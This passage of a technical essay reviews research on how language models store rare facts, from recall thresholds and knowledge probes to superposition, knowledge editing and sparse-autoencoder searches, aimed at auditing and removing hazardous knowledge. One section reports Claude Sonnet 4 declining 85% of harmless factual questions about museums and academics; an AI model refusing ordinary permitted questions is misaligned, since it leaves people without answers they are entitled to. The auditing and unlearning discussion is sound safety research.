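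The threshold implies a rough number of mentions. In the experiment with 320,000 biographies of about 100 tokens each, a 30% share means that each person came up about once per 100 million tokens. If the threshold falls 14-fold for each tenfold increase in model size, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about one mention per 20 billion tokens, or around 700 mentions in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates from a model a hundred times smaller, so it is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. It also applies to recall on request, and in other experiments models retained meaningless strings after a single exposure.

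The concentration of facts in the training data matters as well as the total volume. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the 1.28 million biographies, but when Gu and colleagues removed 44% of them and let the rest appear more often, accuracy rose to almost 40%. They also added short restatements of the main facts (name, birth date, occupation) to real Wikipedia biographies. These additions, equal to 30% of the original token count, multiplied the number of facts learned by 20. A model may therefore learn more from a short data table than from the long article on which the table is based. Deleting part of a hazardous collection could increase what a model learns, as in the first experiment, only if the developer then repeated the remainder more often.

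Real collections will probably not show such a sharp jump. Gu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia mixes simple facts with scientific theories, and that the two may have different thresholds. Scores on a test of the whole subject would then rise gradually even if the model learned each item abruptly.

Developers often try out a data mixture on a small model before they pay to train a large one. The small model's failure to show knowledge of a rare hazardous subject is poor evidence that a large model trained on the same text will lack that knowledge, because the subject may be below the threshold for the small model and above it for the large one.

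### Measuring rare facts in released models

Outsiders can't vary the training data of commercial models, but they can ask the models questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, uses 1,400 factual questions, such as when a little-known museum opened or what an obscure computer scientist works on. Li sorted them into seven tiers of rarity using six models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in tier 3, for instance, if the third model in the series answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six models answered correctly.

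Li compared scores with size for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The logarithm of a model's size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (an R-squared of 0.910). For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the active count (an R-squared of 0.67 against 0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar pattern with invented biographies.

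Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Across 30 pairs of models with and without this option, it raised scores by 2.3 points on average, mostly on questions about moderately rare facts and hardly at all on the rarest. Reasoning may help a model retrieve facts that are hard to reach, but only if the model has stored them.

A subject's fame did not reliably predict which details the models knew. For the most prominent places and institutions, judged by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. For the most obscure ones, they got the name right 30% of the time and the founding year 26%. A famous bridge comes up in thousands of documents, but few of them say when it opened. Li concludes that each specific fact has to be mentioned often enough itself, however often its subject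 comes up. If so, a model can talk fluently about a hazardous field and still lack the specific values that matter, and an auditor would have to ask about those values directly.

The study is weakest where Li uses it to estimate the size of closed models. Its 90% prediction band spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters could mean anything from about 300 billion to 3 trillion. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a re-analysis of the first version by two outside researchers, found that the code handled wrong answers differently from how Li's paper described, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had incorrect answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the top closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset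 in about four days, and that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The revised version has a simpler scoring rule and drops 89 faulty questions.

Refusals are a bigger problem for anyone interested in safety, because Li's scoring treats declining to answer the same as not knowing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, well below the 72.6% of the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On tier 5 questions, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the time, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the drop may reflect a change in when the model answers rather than in what it has stored, although Li can't prove that Sonnet 4 still holds the facts. These were harmless questions about museums and academics. Developers train models to refuse questions about weapons much more firmly, so a low score on those is even weaker evidence about what is in the weights.

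### Facts per parameter and skill per parameter

While factual recall was tracking size, small models were improving quickly at other things. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe this improvement in *Densing Law of LLMs* using a measure called capability density. It measures benchmark performance relative to model size, and does not measure bits of stored knowledge. They trained small reference models and fitted a curve linking parameter count to benchmark scores. For any other model, they use the curve to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, then divide that number by the model's actual parameter count. A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a capability density of 3.

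Among 29 open models, the highest capability density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a Tsinghua University news item on the later journal version, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. In one example from the original paper, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral-7B, equalled or beat it with 35% of the parameters.

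Of the five benchmarks behind the law, only MMLU mainly tests knowledge, while the others test logic, mathematics and programming. Bojie Li therefore checked whether rare facts follow the same trend, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At equal model size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. If models had been doubling the facts they held per parameter every 3.5 months, scores would have risen by about 1.29 points a month.

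Li presents this as falsifying the Densing Law. A more careful reading, from the outside re-analysis, is that the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts and that Li has shown where it stops applying. The flat trend itself survived every check in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, including separate adjustments for each vendor and each model family.

Li also collected developers' published scores on four standard benchmarks and estimated how fast scores on each had risen among models of equal size.

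| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Models | Gain per month at equal size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | 1.99 |

The more a benchmark rewards reasoning, the faster newer models of the same size have improved on it. This pattern is clear enough, although the SimpleQA sample has only ten models.

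The flat trend doesn't show that the models have run out of room for facts, because it would also be flat if developers had kept training their models on rare facts at about the same frequencies, so that each size of model reached about as far down the list as before. A developer who trained a small model intensively on one specialist subject could still put many more facts about that subject into it.

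### Does procedural knowledge compress?

Bojie Li argues that procedural knowledge, or knowing how to carry out a task, can be compressed, but facts like founding years can't. He is right in an obvious sense. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while the method children learn for adding them fits on a page. A network that finds the method no longer needs to store the table, but there is no similar method for producing a list of founding years.

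Rising capability density fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Xiao and colleagues compare every model with a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so longer training can raise a model's density even if the skill takes up as much space as before. The small models of 2023 may have been far from the limit of what they could learn.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine compute budgets and looked for the best balance of parameters and training text for each skill. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so on a fixed budget, doubling the parameters means halving the text. Questions that test knowledge favoured more parameters, and programming tasks favoured more text.

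That might only have reflected the training mixture, which was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code, so the team varied the shares and compared the two skills at equal shares. Knowledge still needed larger models. The team hypothesizes that this is because knowledge is harder to compress than code, but they could run the comparison only on the smallest budget. The study also uses programming to represent reasoning in general, and other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

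Tests covering many less common programming languages seemed to need more parameters than tests covering only Python, which suggests that the division between facts and procedures isn't clean. A programmer who moves to an unfamiliar language keeps the skill but has to learn new names and conventions, which are facts. Roberts and colleagues did not have enough suitable tests to confirm the pattern.

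Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) come closest to measuring a procedure in bits, in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They studied questions that require two facts in succession, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The procedure is to look up Bob's mother, then her boss. They invented up to 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to others and four further attributes, and trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters. On questions that need only one fact, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, somewhat less than the usual 2.

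A model could answer two-step questions in three ways, each needing a different amount of storage. This example has 1,000 people and counts only the 17 relations. Each relation picks one person out of 1,000, which takes about 10 bits.

- If the model stores each relation once and uses the same store for both steps, it needs 17 × 10 = 170 bits per person.
- If it keeps one copy of the relations for the first step and another for the second, it needs 340 bits.
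- If it memorizes the answer to every two-step question separately, it needs 17 × 17 × 10 = 2,890 bits.

When the models had to answer straight away, their storage best fitted two copies of the facts. A transformer passes each word through its layers once, in order. By the time it has found Bob's mother, it may already be past the layers that hold the facts about bosses, so it needs another copy in later layers. When the models wrote out the intermediate answer first, the results fitted a single copy. They could then go through all the layers again with the name of Bob's mother in the text.

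The pattern of mistakes supported the same account. Models could not use a fact in two-step questions if they had been trained on it only in one-step questions, as one would expect if the second copy had never formed. However, attempts to read the intermediate answer from the models' internal activity failed, and Johnston and colleagues describe the evidence from storage as supportive but not conclusive. They also found that very small models could get stuck memorizing each answer separately, even though looking up the two facts in turn would have worked better.

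A procedure can greatly reduce storage, from 2,890 bits to 340 in the example, and still require the model to store some facts more than once. The amount of duplication depends on how the model works, and a model that reasons in writing can apply the same skill with fewer stored bits than one that has to answer at once. Johnston and colleagues did not count the bits for the procedure itself (roughly, the instruction to look up one thing and then another), because they don't grow with the number of people.

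Procedures also compete for a model's limited capacity. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. They chose this task with *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) in mind. It has nearly 100 million possible questions, far more than a 70-million-parameter model could store as separate answers. The models still showed a threshold like the one for biographies. A model that was too small, or that saw examples too rarely, did not learn the method at all.

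Models can gain some skill from text with no subject matter. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models first on abstract, structured data improved what they later learned from ordinary language, code and mathematics. A developer who removes hazardous documents from the training data should therefore not expect to remove the general skills needed to use those documents.

There is no accepted figure for how many bits per parameter procedures take up. Counting bits requires a list of the alternatives, such as the 200 cities where an invented person might have been born, and nobody can list the alternatives to knowing how to debug a program. It is also unclear how to divide a skill's bits among the tasks that use it, since the same ability to follow instructions in order is used in programming, chemistry and cooking.

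### Illustration: a recipe for bread

Suppose a bread recipe specifies eight numbers: the amounts of flour, water, salt and yeast, two rising times, an oven temperature and a baking time. If each could plausibly take 32 values, each number carries 5 bits, and the recipe contains 40 bits of facts to store. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes the capacity of 20 parameters. The order of the steps adds little, because anyone who understands cooking knows that the dough has to be mixed before it goes into the oven.

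Using the recipe takes general skill. The cook may need to double the quantities, convert Fahrenheit to Celsius or work back from dinner time to decide when to start. A model that can do these things for one recipe can do them for nearly all, so it needs almost no extra parameters to apply these skills to another recipe.

Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by practice and find it hard to put into words. An experienced baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough. Cookbooks convey some of this with phrases like "smooth and elastic", and forums are full of people asking why their loaf came out dense. A language model can store these descriptions and use them to suggest what went wrong. It can't learn from text what nobody has written down, and a reader of the description still needs practice to learn how the dough should feel.

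Recipes for an ordinary white loaf appear in so many places that even a small model should store the numbers in them. A regional bread described in only a few local books might appear too rarely for a small model to store its numbers, but often enough for a large one. The small model could still be just as good at adjusting the recipe once it had the numbers. It might even estimate a missing rising time from the amount of yeast and the room temperature.

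Testing a model only on the oven temperature would reveal nothing about whether it could rescue a failing dough. Its ability to find an error in a full recipe it was given would also be little evidence of whether it had already stored that recipe.

### Larger models and newer models

Within a family trained on similar text, a larger model will probably store rarer facts. An auditor moving from a smaller model to a larger one therefore needs new questions about details too obscure for the smaller model, and can't assume the larger one will fail where the smaller one did.

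A newer model of the same size may know roughly as many rare facts as the old one but be much better at using them. A gain of 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond adds up to 24 points in a year. Old results on factual recall may still be roughly valid for such a model if the developer has not added specialist text to the training data, but results on troubleshooting or planning go out of date within months.

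The two kinds of change can also work in opposite directions. A developer might replace a 70-billion-parameter model with a newer 7-billion-parameter one that does equally well on reasoning benchmarks. Based on the slope Bojie Li found, the new model would score about 16 points lower on his factual questions. It might have lost hazardous knowledge in the same way, but someone who supplied the missing facts in the prompt would get the same skill from a model that runs on cheaper hardware.

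Multiple-choice tests like WMDP don't show whether a newer model scores higher because it has stored more biology or because it is better at ruling out wrong options with the same knowledge. To tell these apart, an auditor could add open-ended questions about arbitrary details that can't be worked out by reasoning, and separate tasks that supply all the necessary facts and test what the model can do with them.

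## Superposition: how a network represents more things than it has dimensions

Step 2 of the density argument is that dense storage makes different items share the same weights. Researchers who study the insides of networks usually discuss sharing in terms of superposition, which concerns a network's activity rather than its weights. A layer's activity is the list of numbers it computes for one input, and the length of that list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. The activity changes with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

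A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog, that the network represents as a direction in this space. When the property is present, the layer's activity points partly along that direction, and later layers can measure how far. Features whose directions are at right angles don't affect each other's measurements, but a space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* such directions. A network in superposition represents more than *m* features by using directions that aren't all at right angles, so measuring one feature can also pick up others.

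### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce this arrangement. They made up inputs from features of their own choosing and trained tiny networks to squeeze a long list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of features and *h* is the shorter list. Each column of the weight grid *W* is the direction of one feature, *b* is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x*′ and *x*, and errors on features the team marked as important count for more.

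In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When the features were sparse (usually zero), it represented all five, with their directions spread out like the points of a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, because a measurement along one direction also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features share one dimension, the first as +1 and the second as −1, and each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. If only one is present, the sign identifies it. If both are present, they add up to 0, the same value as when neither is present, so both readings are wrong. This happens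 with probability *p*², giving an expected error of 2*p*². Reserving the dimension for one feature and always reading the other as absent gives an expected error of *p*, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature is present 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

This works only because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of the shared dimension explains half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. Researchers often use linear readouts, called probes, to check whether a network represents a feature. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

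Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. For arrows of length 1, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. In a pentagon, a feature overlaps itself by 1, its two neighbours by 0.31 and the other two by −0.81. The squares add up to 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. Two features that point in opposite directions get half a dimension each. When the team varied a feature's importance and sparsity in small experiments, the feature switched abruptly between having its own dimension, sharing one and having none.

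Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied larger toy networks, with 10,000 features and an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, some features got no direction, even though all were equally common. Every feature got one above a critical width, which grows roughly as *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the number of features and *E* the average number active at once. When some features were rarer than others, the rare ones were the last to get a direction as width increased. This resembles the threshold for rare facts that Gu and colleagues found in language models, although the toy networks only had to reproduce their input.

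Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks put features that tend to occur together at right angles when there was room. When there wasn't, the networks merged two correlated features into a single direction that recorded roughly their sum and lost the difference between them. Ordinary and hazardous biology presumably appear together in many documents. If language models behaved like the toy networks, a shortage of room could blend the two subjects, while a wider model could keep them apart. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far their findings generalize to real networks.

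Networks can put individual examples in superposition as well as general features. This matters for stored facts, such as one person's birth date, which are not general properties of text. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained similar two-dimensional networks on limited sets of examples, each built from 10,000 possible features. With few examples, the feature directions looked disorderly, but the activity for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. With many examples, the networks represented five general features in a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. Between these two extremes, the networks showed the same double descent that Morris and colleagues saw in language models. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reports that repeating one example five times in a set of 30,000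 was enough for it to displace one of the five general features.

### Room for directions in 4,096 dimensions

Five arrows pointing in different directions crowd a sheet of paper, but a space with many dimensions has room for far more. Some models with about 7 billion parameters have layers 4,096 numbers wide. Two random vectors of length 1 in such a layer typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so they are within about one degree of perpendicular.

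In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use a classical result to work out how evenly a network can spread its directions. When there are many more directions than dimensions (*m*), at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√*m* or more. If every pair overlaps by exactly the minimum, there can be at most *m*(*m* + 1)/2 directions, or roughly *m*²/2 (about 8.4 million for 4,096 dimensions). In trained toy networks, the number of strongly represented features was close to *m*²/2.

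The limit of 8.4 million applies only to perfectly even arrangements. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on why networks lose old knowledge, points out that the number of directions can grow exponentially with the width if somewhat larger overlaps are acceptable. For example, among 10¹⁷ random directions in 4,096 dimensions, probably no two would overlap by more than 0.2.

The tighter limit is on how many features can be active at once. If 100 other features are active at full strength and each overlaps a given feature by 1/64 in one direction or the other, their combined interference is typically 10/64, or about 16%, of the signal. If 4,096 are active, the interference is as strong as the signal. A layer could therefore have directions for millions of features, as long as any one passage of text involves only a small share of them.

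A network also needs far less space to represent something as a direction than to store facts about it. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have called "capacity", and describe a mathematical result showing that two of them differ. If only a few features are active at a time, a network can represent *n* yes-or-no features with a width proportional to log *n*. But a network design that can be set to compute any chosen list of *n* combinations, such as "A and B are both present", needs at least about *n* log *n* bits of parameters. Superposition therefore doesn't get around the limit on bits per parameter. A grid of 4,096 × 4,096 weights has 16.8 million parameters and, at 2 bits each, holds about 34 million bits of facts, however many directions fit in the layer that feeds it.

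### Loss and width in language models

Liu and colleagues used a toy network to test whether superposition explains why larger language models make better predictions. They adjusted how many features the network represented by changing the training settings. With weak superposition, it represented only the most common features, and the benefit of extra width depended on how common the remaining features were. With strong superposition, it represented all of them, and the loss was inversely proportional to width over a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the loss depends on squared interference, and squaring an overlap of 1/√*m* gives 1/*m*, where *m* is the width.

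They then examined four families of open-weight models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the final grid of weights, which turns a model's activity into a score for every possible next token. The average squared overlap between tokens was roughly proportional to 1/*m*. To describe the loss, they fitted the formula

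loss = *C*/*m*^α + constant

and got an exponent α of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy network predicts. At 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on model size. An exponent of 1 would remove 50%.

Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements concern the output head and don't identify what drives the loss throughout the network. Overlap in the head is also unavoidable, because a space of a few thousand dimensions can't fit a separate direction for each of more than 50,000 tokens with all of them at right angles. The fit suggests that models arrange those directions efficiently, but it isn't evidence about how the middle layers represent chemistry. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the layers before the head contribute to the loss. They expect this contribution to fall at a similar rate as models grow, but did not measure it separately.

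Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, found a similar pattern over training time. Superposition made their toy network's loss fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, regardless of how often each feature occurred. The team has not tested this in a language model.

Superposition is harder to measure in the middle layers because nobody has a list of the features there. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) gives this as its reason for using artificial data in which the features are known. For real models, researchers have to estimate the features first, for example with feature dictionaries, and the accuracy of the dictionary limits the accuracy of their overlap estimate.

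### Overlapping directions, shared weights and entangled subjects

Superposition, entanglement between whole subjects, and the storage of many facts in one weight matrix can occur separately, and they have different consequences for someone trying to remove knowledge. People arguing about density often treat them as the same thing.

An associative memory with four weights can store two capitals. The key for France, (1, 2), is at right angles to the key for Japan, (2, −1). The answers are (1, 1) for Paris and (1, −1) for Tokyo. As before, storing a fact means multiplying its answer by its key and adding the result to the grid.

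| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France–Paris | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan–Tokyo | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Stored weights | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Multiplying the stored grid by the key for France gives (5, 5), which is five times the answer for Paris. The key for Japan gives (5, −5), five times the answer for Tokyo. Every weight contains a contribution from both facts, but the facts don't interfere with each other because neither the keys nor the answers overlap.

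Someone who knows Japan's key and answer can easily remove it by subtracting the Japan row from the stored weights, which leaves France at (5, 5) and changes the output for Japan to (0, 0). Setting individual weights to zero would fail, because zeroing any one of the four damages both facts. Shared weights therefore prevent someone from removing a fact by deleting parameters, but they don't rule out removing it cleanly in other ways.

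Directions can also overlap without causing interference between subjects. Suppose a layer has four dimensions, with five baking features arranged as a pentagon in the first two and five gardening features arranged as a pentagon in the other two. The baking features all interfere with one another, but not with the gardening features. A developer could erase everything in the first two dimensions and leave gardening intact.

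Two subjects can also be entangled without superposition. Suppose a network represents "temperature" in a dimension of its own, at right angles to every other feature, and uses it to answer questions about both ovens and greenhouses. Erasing that feature would make the network worse at both subjects, even though no directions overlap. Hazardous and ordinary biology could be entangled this way because they rely on the same general laboratory knowledge, and making the model larger would not remove that dependence.

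In real networks, when features share dimensions, the connections between them can end up sharing weights too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that this has to happen when two successive layers both have overlapping features. They describe their informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, as very preliminary. In their simplest example, two features lie in opposite directions along one dimension, and the network has to double both. It does so with a single weight of 2, so changing the weight for one feature changes it for the other.

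Overlap also creates accidental connections between features, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights. In their more realistic toy networks, these could be as large as useful connections, so a researcher could not tell the two apart by size alone. This makes it harder to trace how a model uses a piece of knowledge by reading its weights.

Entanglement between the hazardous subject and subjects the developer wants to keep matters most for removal. Wybitul and colleagues varied this entanglement directly in their controlled experiment. Overlap among the hazardous features themselves matters much less, because a developer removing all of them has no reason to protect one from another.

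### Interference between edited facts

Some of the best evidence that individual facts overlap comes from knowledge editing, in which a developer corrects a fact in a trained model without retraining it. Widely used methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat part of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory and add a correction to its weights. A single edit usually works, but after dozens or hundreds of edits in a row, the model's performance degrades severely.

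Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived what these edits do to facts that nobody meant to change. After *n* edits, the layer's output for an untouched fact *j* has shifted by

*p*(*k*₁, *k*ⱼ) *δ*₁ + *p*(*k*₂, *k*ⱼ) *δ*₂ + … + *p*(*k*ₙ, *k*ⱼ) *δ*ₙ

Here *δ*ᵢ is the change that edit *i* makes to its own target, *k*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are the keys of the two facts, and *p* measures how much the keys overlap. *p* is 0 when the keys are at right angles and 1 when they are the same. Hu and colleagues calculate *p* after whitening the keys, which rescales them to even out how much they vary in different directions. If every *p* were 0, a developer could keep editing without disturbing anything else.

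Suppose each edit overlaps an unrelated fact by 0.02, so that it shifts that fact 2% as much as it shifts its target. After 100 edits of equal size, the unrelated fact would have shifted twice as much as one edit shifts its target if all the edits pushed it the same way, but only about 20% as much if they pushed in random directions. Hu and colleagues argue that the interference accumulates linearly, as in the first case. They also found that the overlaps average about zero, so some pushes probably cancel.

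Researchers measured overlap in real models by comparing 128 facts in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values of *p*, the measure of overlap, were close to 0, but a few pairs overlapped strongly. In the first layer of GPT-J, the keys for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a *p* of 1.00. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would therefore change Bukovsky's too. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had a *p* of 1.00. The paired items are similar in name or type, and the first layer has done little processing beyond the words themselves, so these high values may reflect similar wording more than crowded storage.

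Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Their derivation explains how overlap causes damage, but later methods suggest that failure also depends on how the edits are made. *UltraEdit* (2025) reduces interference by making the smallest change to the weights that best satisfies a group of edits together. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In its examples, Llama-3-8B still answered well about both early and recent edits after 20,000 edits, while other methods often failed or produced garbled text. Overlap makes careless edits damaging, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how many facts a developer can change.

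### Less overlap in larger models

Hu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. In the larger models, the values of *p* were more tightly concentrated around 0, so the facts overlapped less.

A model can store more knowledge with less interference between individual facts if it is also wider. Larger models generally know more, including rarer facts, and are usually wider as well. Doubling the width of an associative memory gives it four times as many weights, so at the same number of bits per parameter it can store four times as many facts. The typical overlap between two random keys also shrinks by a factor of √2, so two facts tend to interfere less.

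The total interference on each fact, √*N*/*d*, stays the same in this example because quadrupling the number of facts *N* doubles √*N*, and the width *d* also doubles. An edit to one fact would disturb each of the others less, but there would be four times as many to disturb. At a fixed width, adding facts does increase the total interference, so the density argument still holds in a narrower form, based on how much a model stores relative to its size rather than how much it stores altogether.

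We can't tell from this experiment whether density has this effect in real models, because Hu and colleagues did not measure how many bits each model stored. They also used the same 128 facts throughout, so they did not test the rarer facts that only the larger models know. Their main statistic, kurtosis, measures overlap indirectly, by describing how sharply the values peak and how far the extremes extend.

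The differences between families are harder to interpret. The Llama 2 models showed more overlap than some much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to architecture. But Llama 2 also trained on several times as much text as Pythia, so it may store more knowledge per parameter, which under the density argument would also increase overlap. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train models of the same design and size to hold different amounts of knowledge and compare their overlap.

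## Can hazardous knowledge be found inside the weights?

Overlap makes a model harder to read, but an auditor with access to its internals can still search for hazardous knowledge in three ways. In a feature search, the auditor looks for a direction in the model's activity that becomes active when the text concerns the hazard. In a parameter search, the auditor tries to identify the weights that hold a particular fact. In a recognition test, the auditor shows the model a question with several possible answers and checks whether the model's activity distinguishes the correct one, even if the model chooses another.

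These searches can give different results for the same model. A model that refuses questions about a weapon has to recognize the subject, so it may have a feature for the weapon even if its weights store few details about it.

### Dictionaries of features

The usual tool for a feature search is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on recordings of a model's activity. It rewrites each recording as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions:

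*x*′ = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *x*′ is the reconstruction of the activity *x*, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction of length 1, and each *f* is the strength of that entry, which is zero or positive. Training minimizes

‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers label an entry afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most, rather than choosing the concepts in advance.

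In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity. Some entries responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, some to security flaws in code, and some to dangerous content such as the production of bioweapons. The team warns against reading much into the existence of such entries alone, since knowing about lies, for example, is different from being able to lie.

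Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Rarity explained much of what the dictionaries missed. For 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), the team compared each concept's frequency in text with its presence in the dictionaries. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live entries, meaning those that became active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million live ones, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. The team would expect to need about a billion live entries to find a feature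 for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Models can probably store much rarer things than that. The earlier extrapolation from Gu and colleagues' experiments suggested that a model with 7 billion parameters could learn facts mentioned about once per 20 billion tokens. Under Anthropic's rule, a dictionary would need around 20 billion live entries to include something that rare, over 1,600 times as many as the largest one had. Both numbers are rough, and a fact about a person is not the same as a concept with a one-word name, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were far off.

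It is unclear whether the threshold depends on how often a concept appears in Claude's training data or in the dictionary's. Anthropic trained the dictionaries on text much like Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the dictionary's data sets the threshold, an auditor could lower it by training a dictionary on text about the hazard, but the team did not test this.

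### Why a missing feature is weak evidence of absence

A model can represent a concept without giving it a direction of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. A hazardous substance could likewise be represented by a combination of ordinary chemical features, none of which would alarm someone reading the labels. The substance could also have its own feature in a layer the auditor did not examine, or in the part of the activity that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

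Enlarging the dictionary adds fewer new concepts than entries. One San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this as a common pattern, in which many of the extra entries are narrower versions of existing features. Some extra entries do represent new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features in Anthropic's two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest.

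Searches aimed at hazards have so far turned up mostly broad topics. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) searched a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, using the words "Biology" and "Cybersecurity". The top results had labels like "cellular functions" and "encryption". The paper presents this as a success because it aimed to find features related to the WMDP subjects. The result would not help an auditor much, since any biology student's questions would activate the same biology features.

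A narrower approach is to pick entries that are often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely active on harmless ones. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) attributes this method to earlier work. To use it, the auditor needs a collection of hazardous texts. The entries also show only that the model can distinguish the two kinds of text, which it might do without being able to answer any questions about the hazard.

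### Dictionaries and simpler tools

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders cooled in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared them with linear probes, an older tool that researchers train on labelled examples. They tested how well each detected harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The probes did better and needed little compute, and the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried several other uses, such as spotting low-quality datasets, and got similar results with simpler methods.

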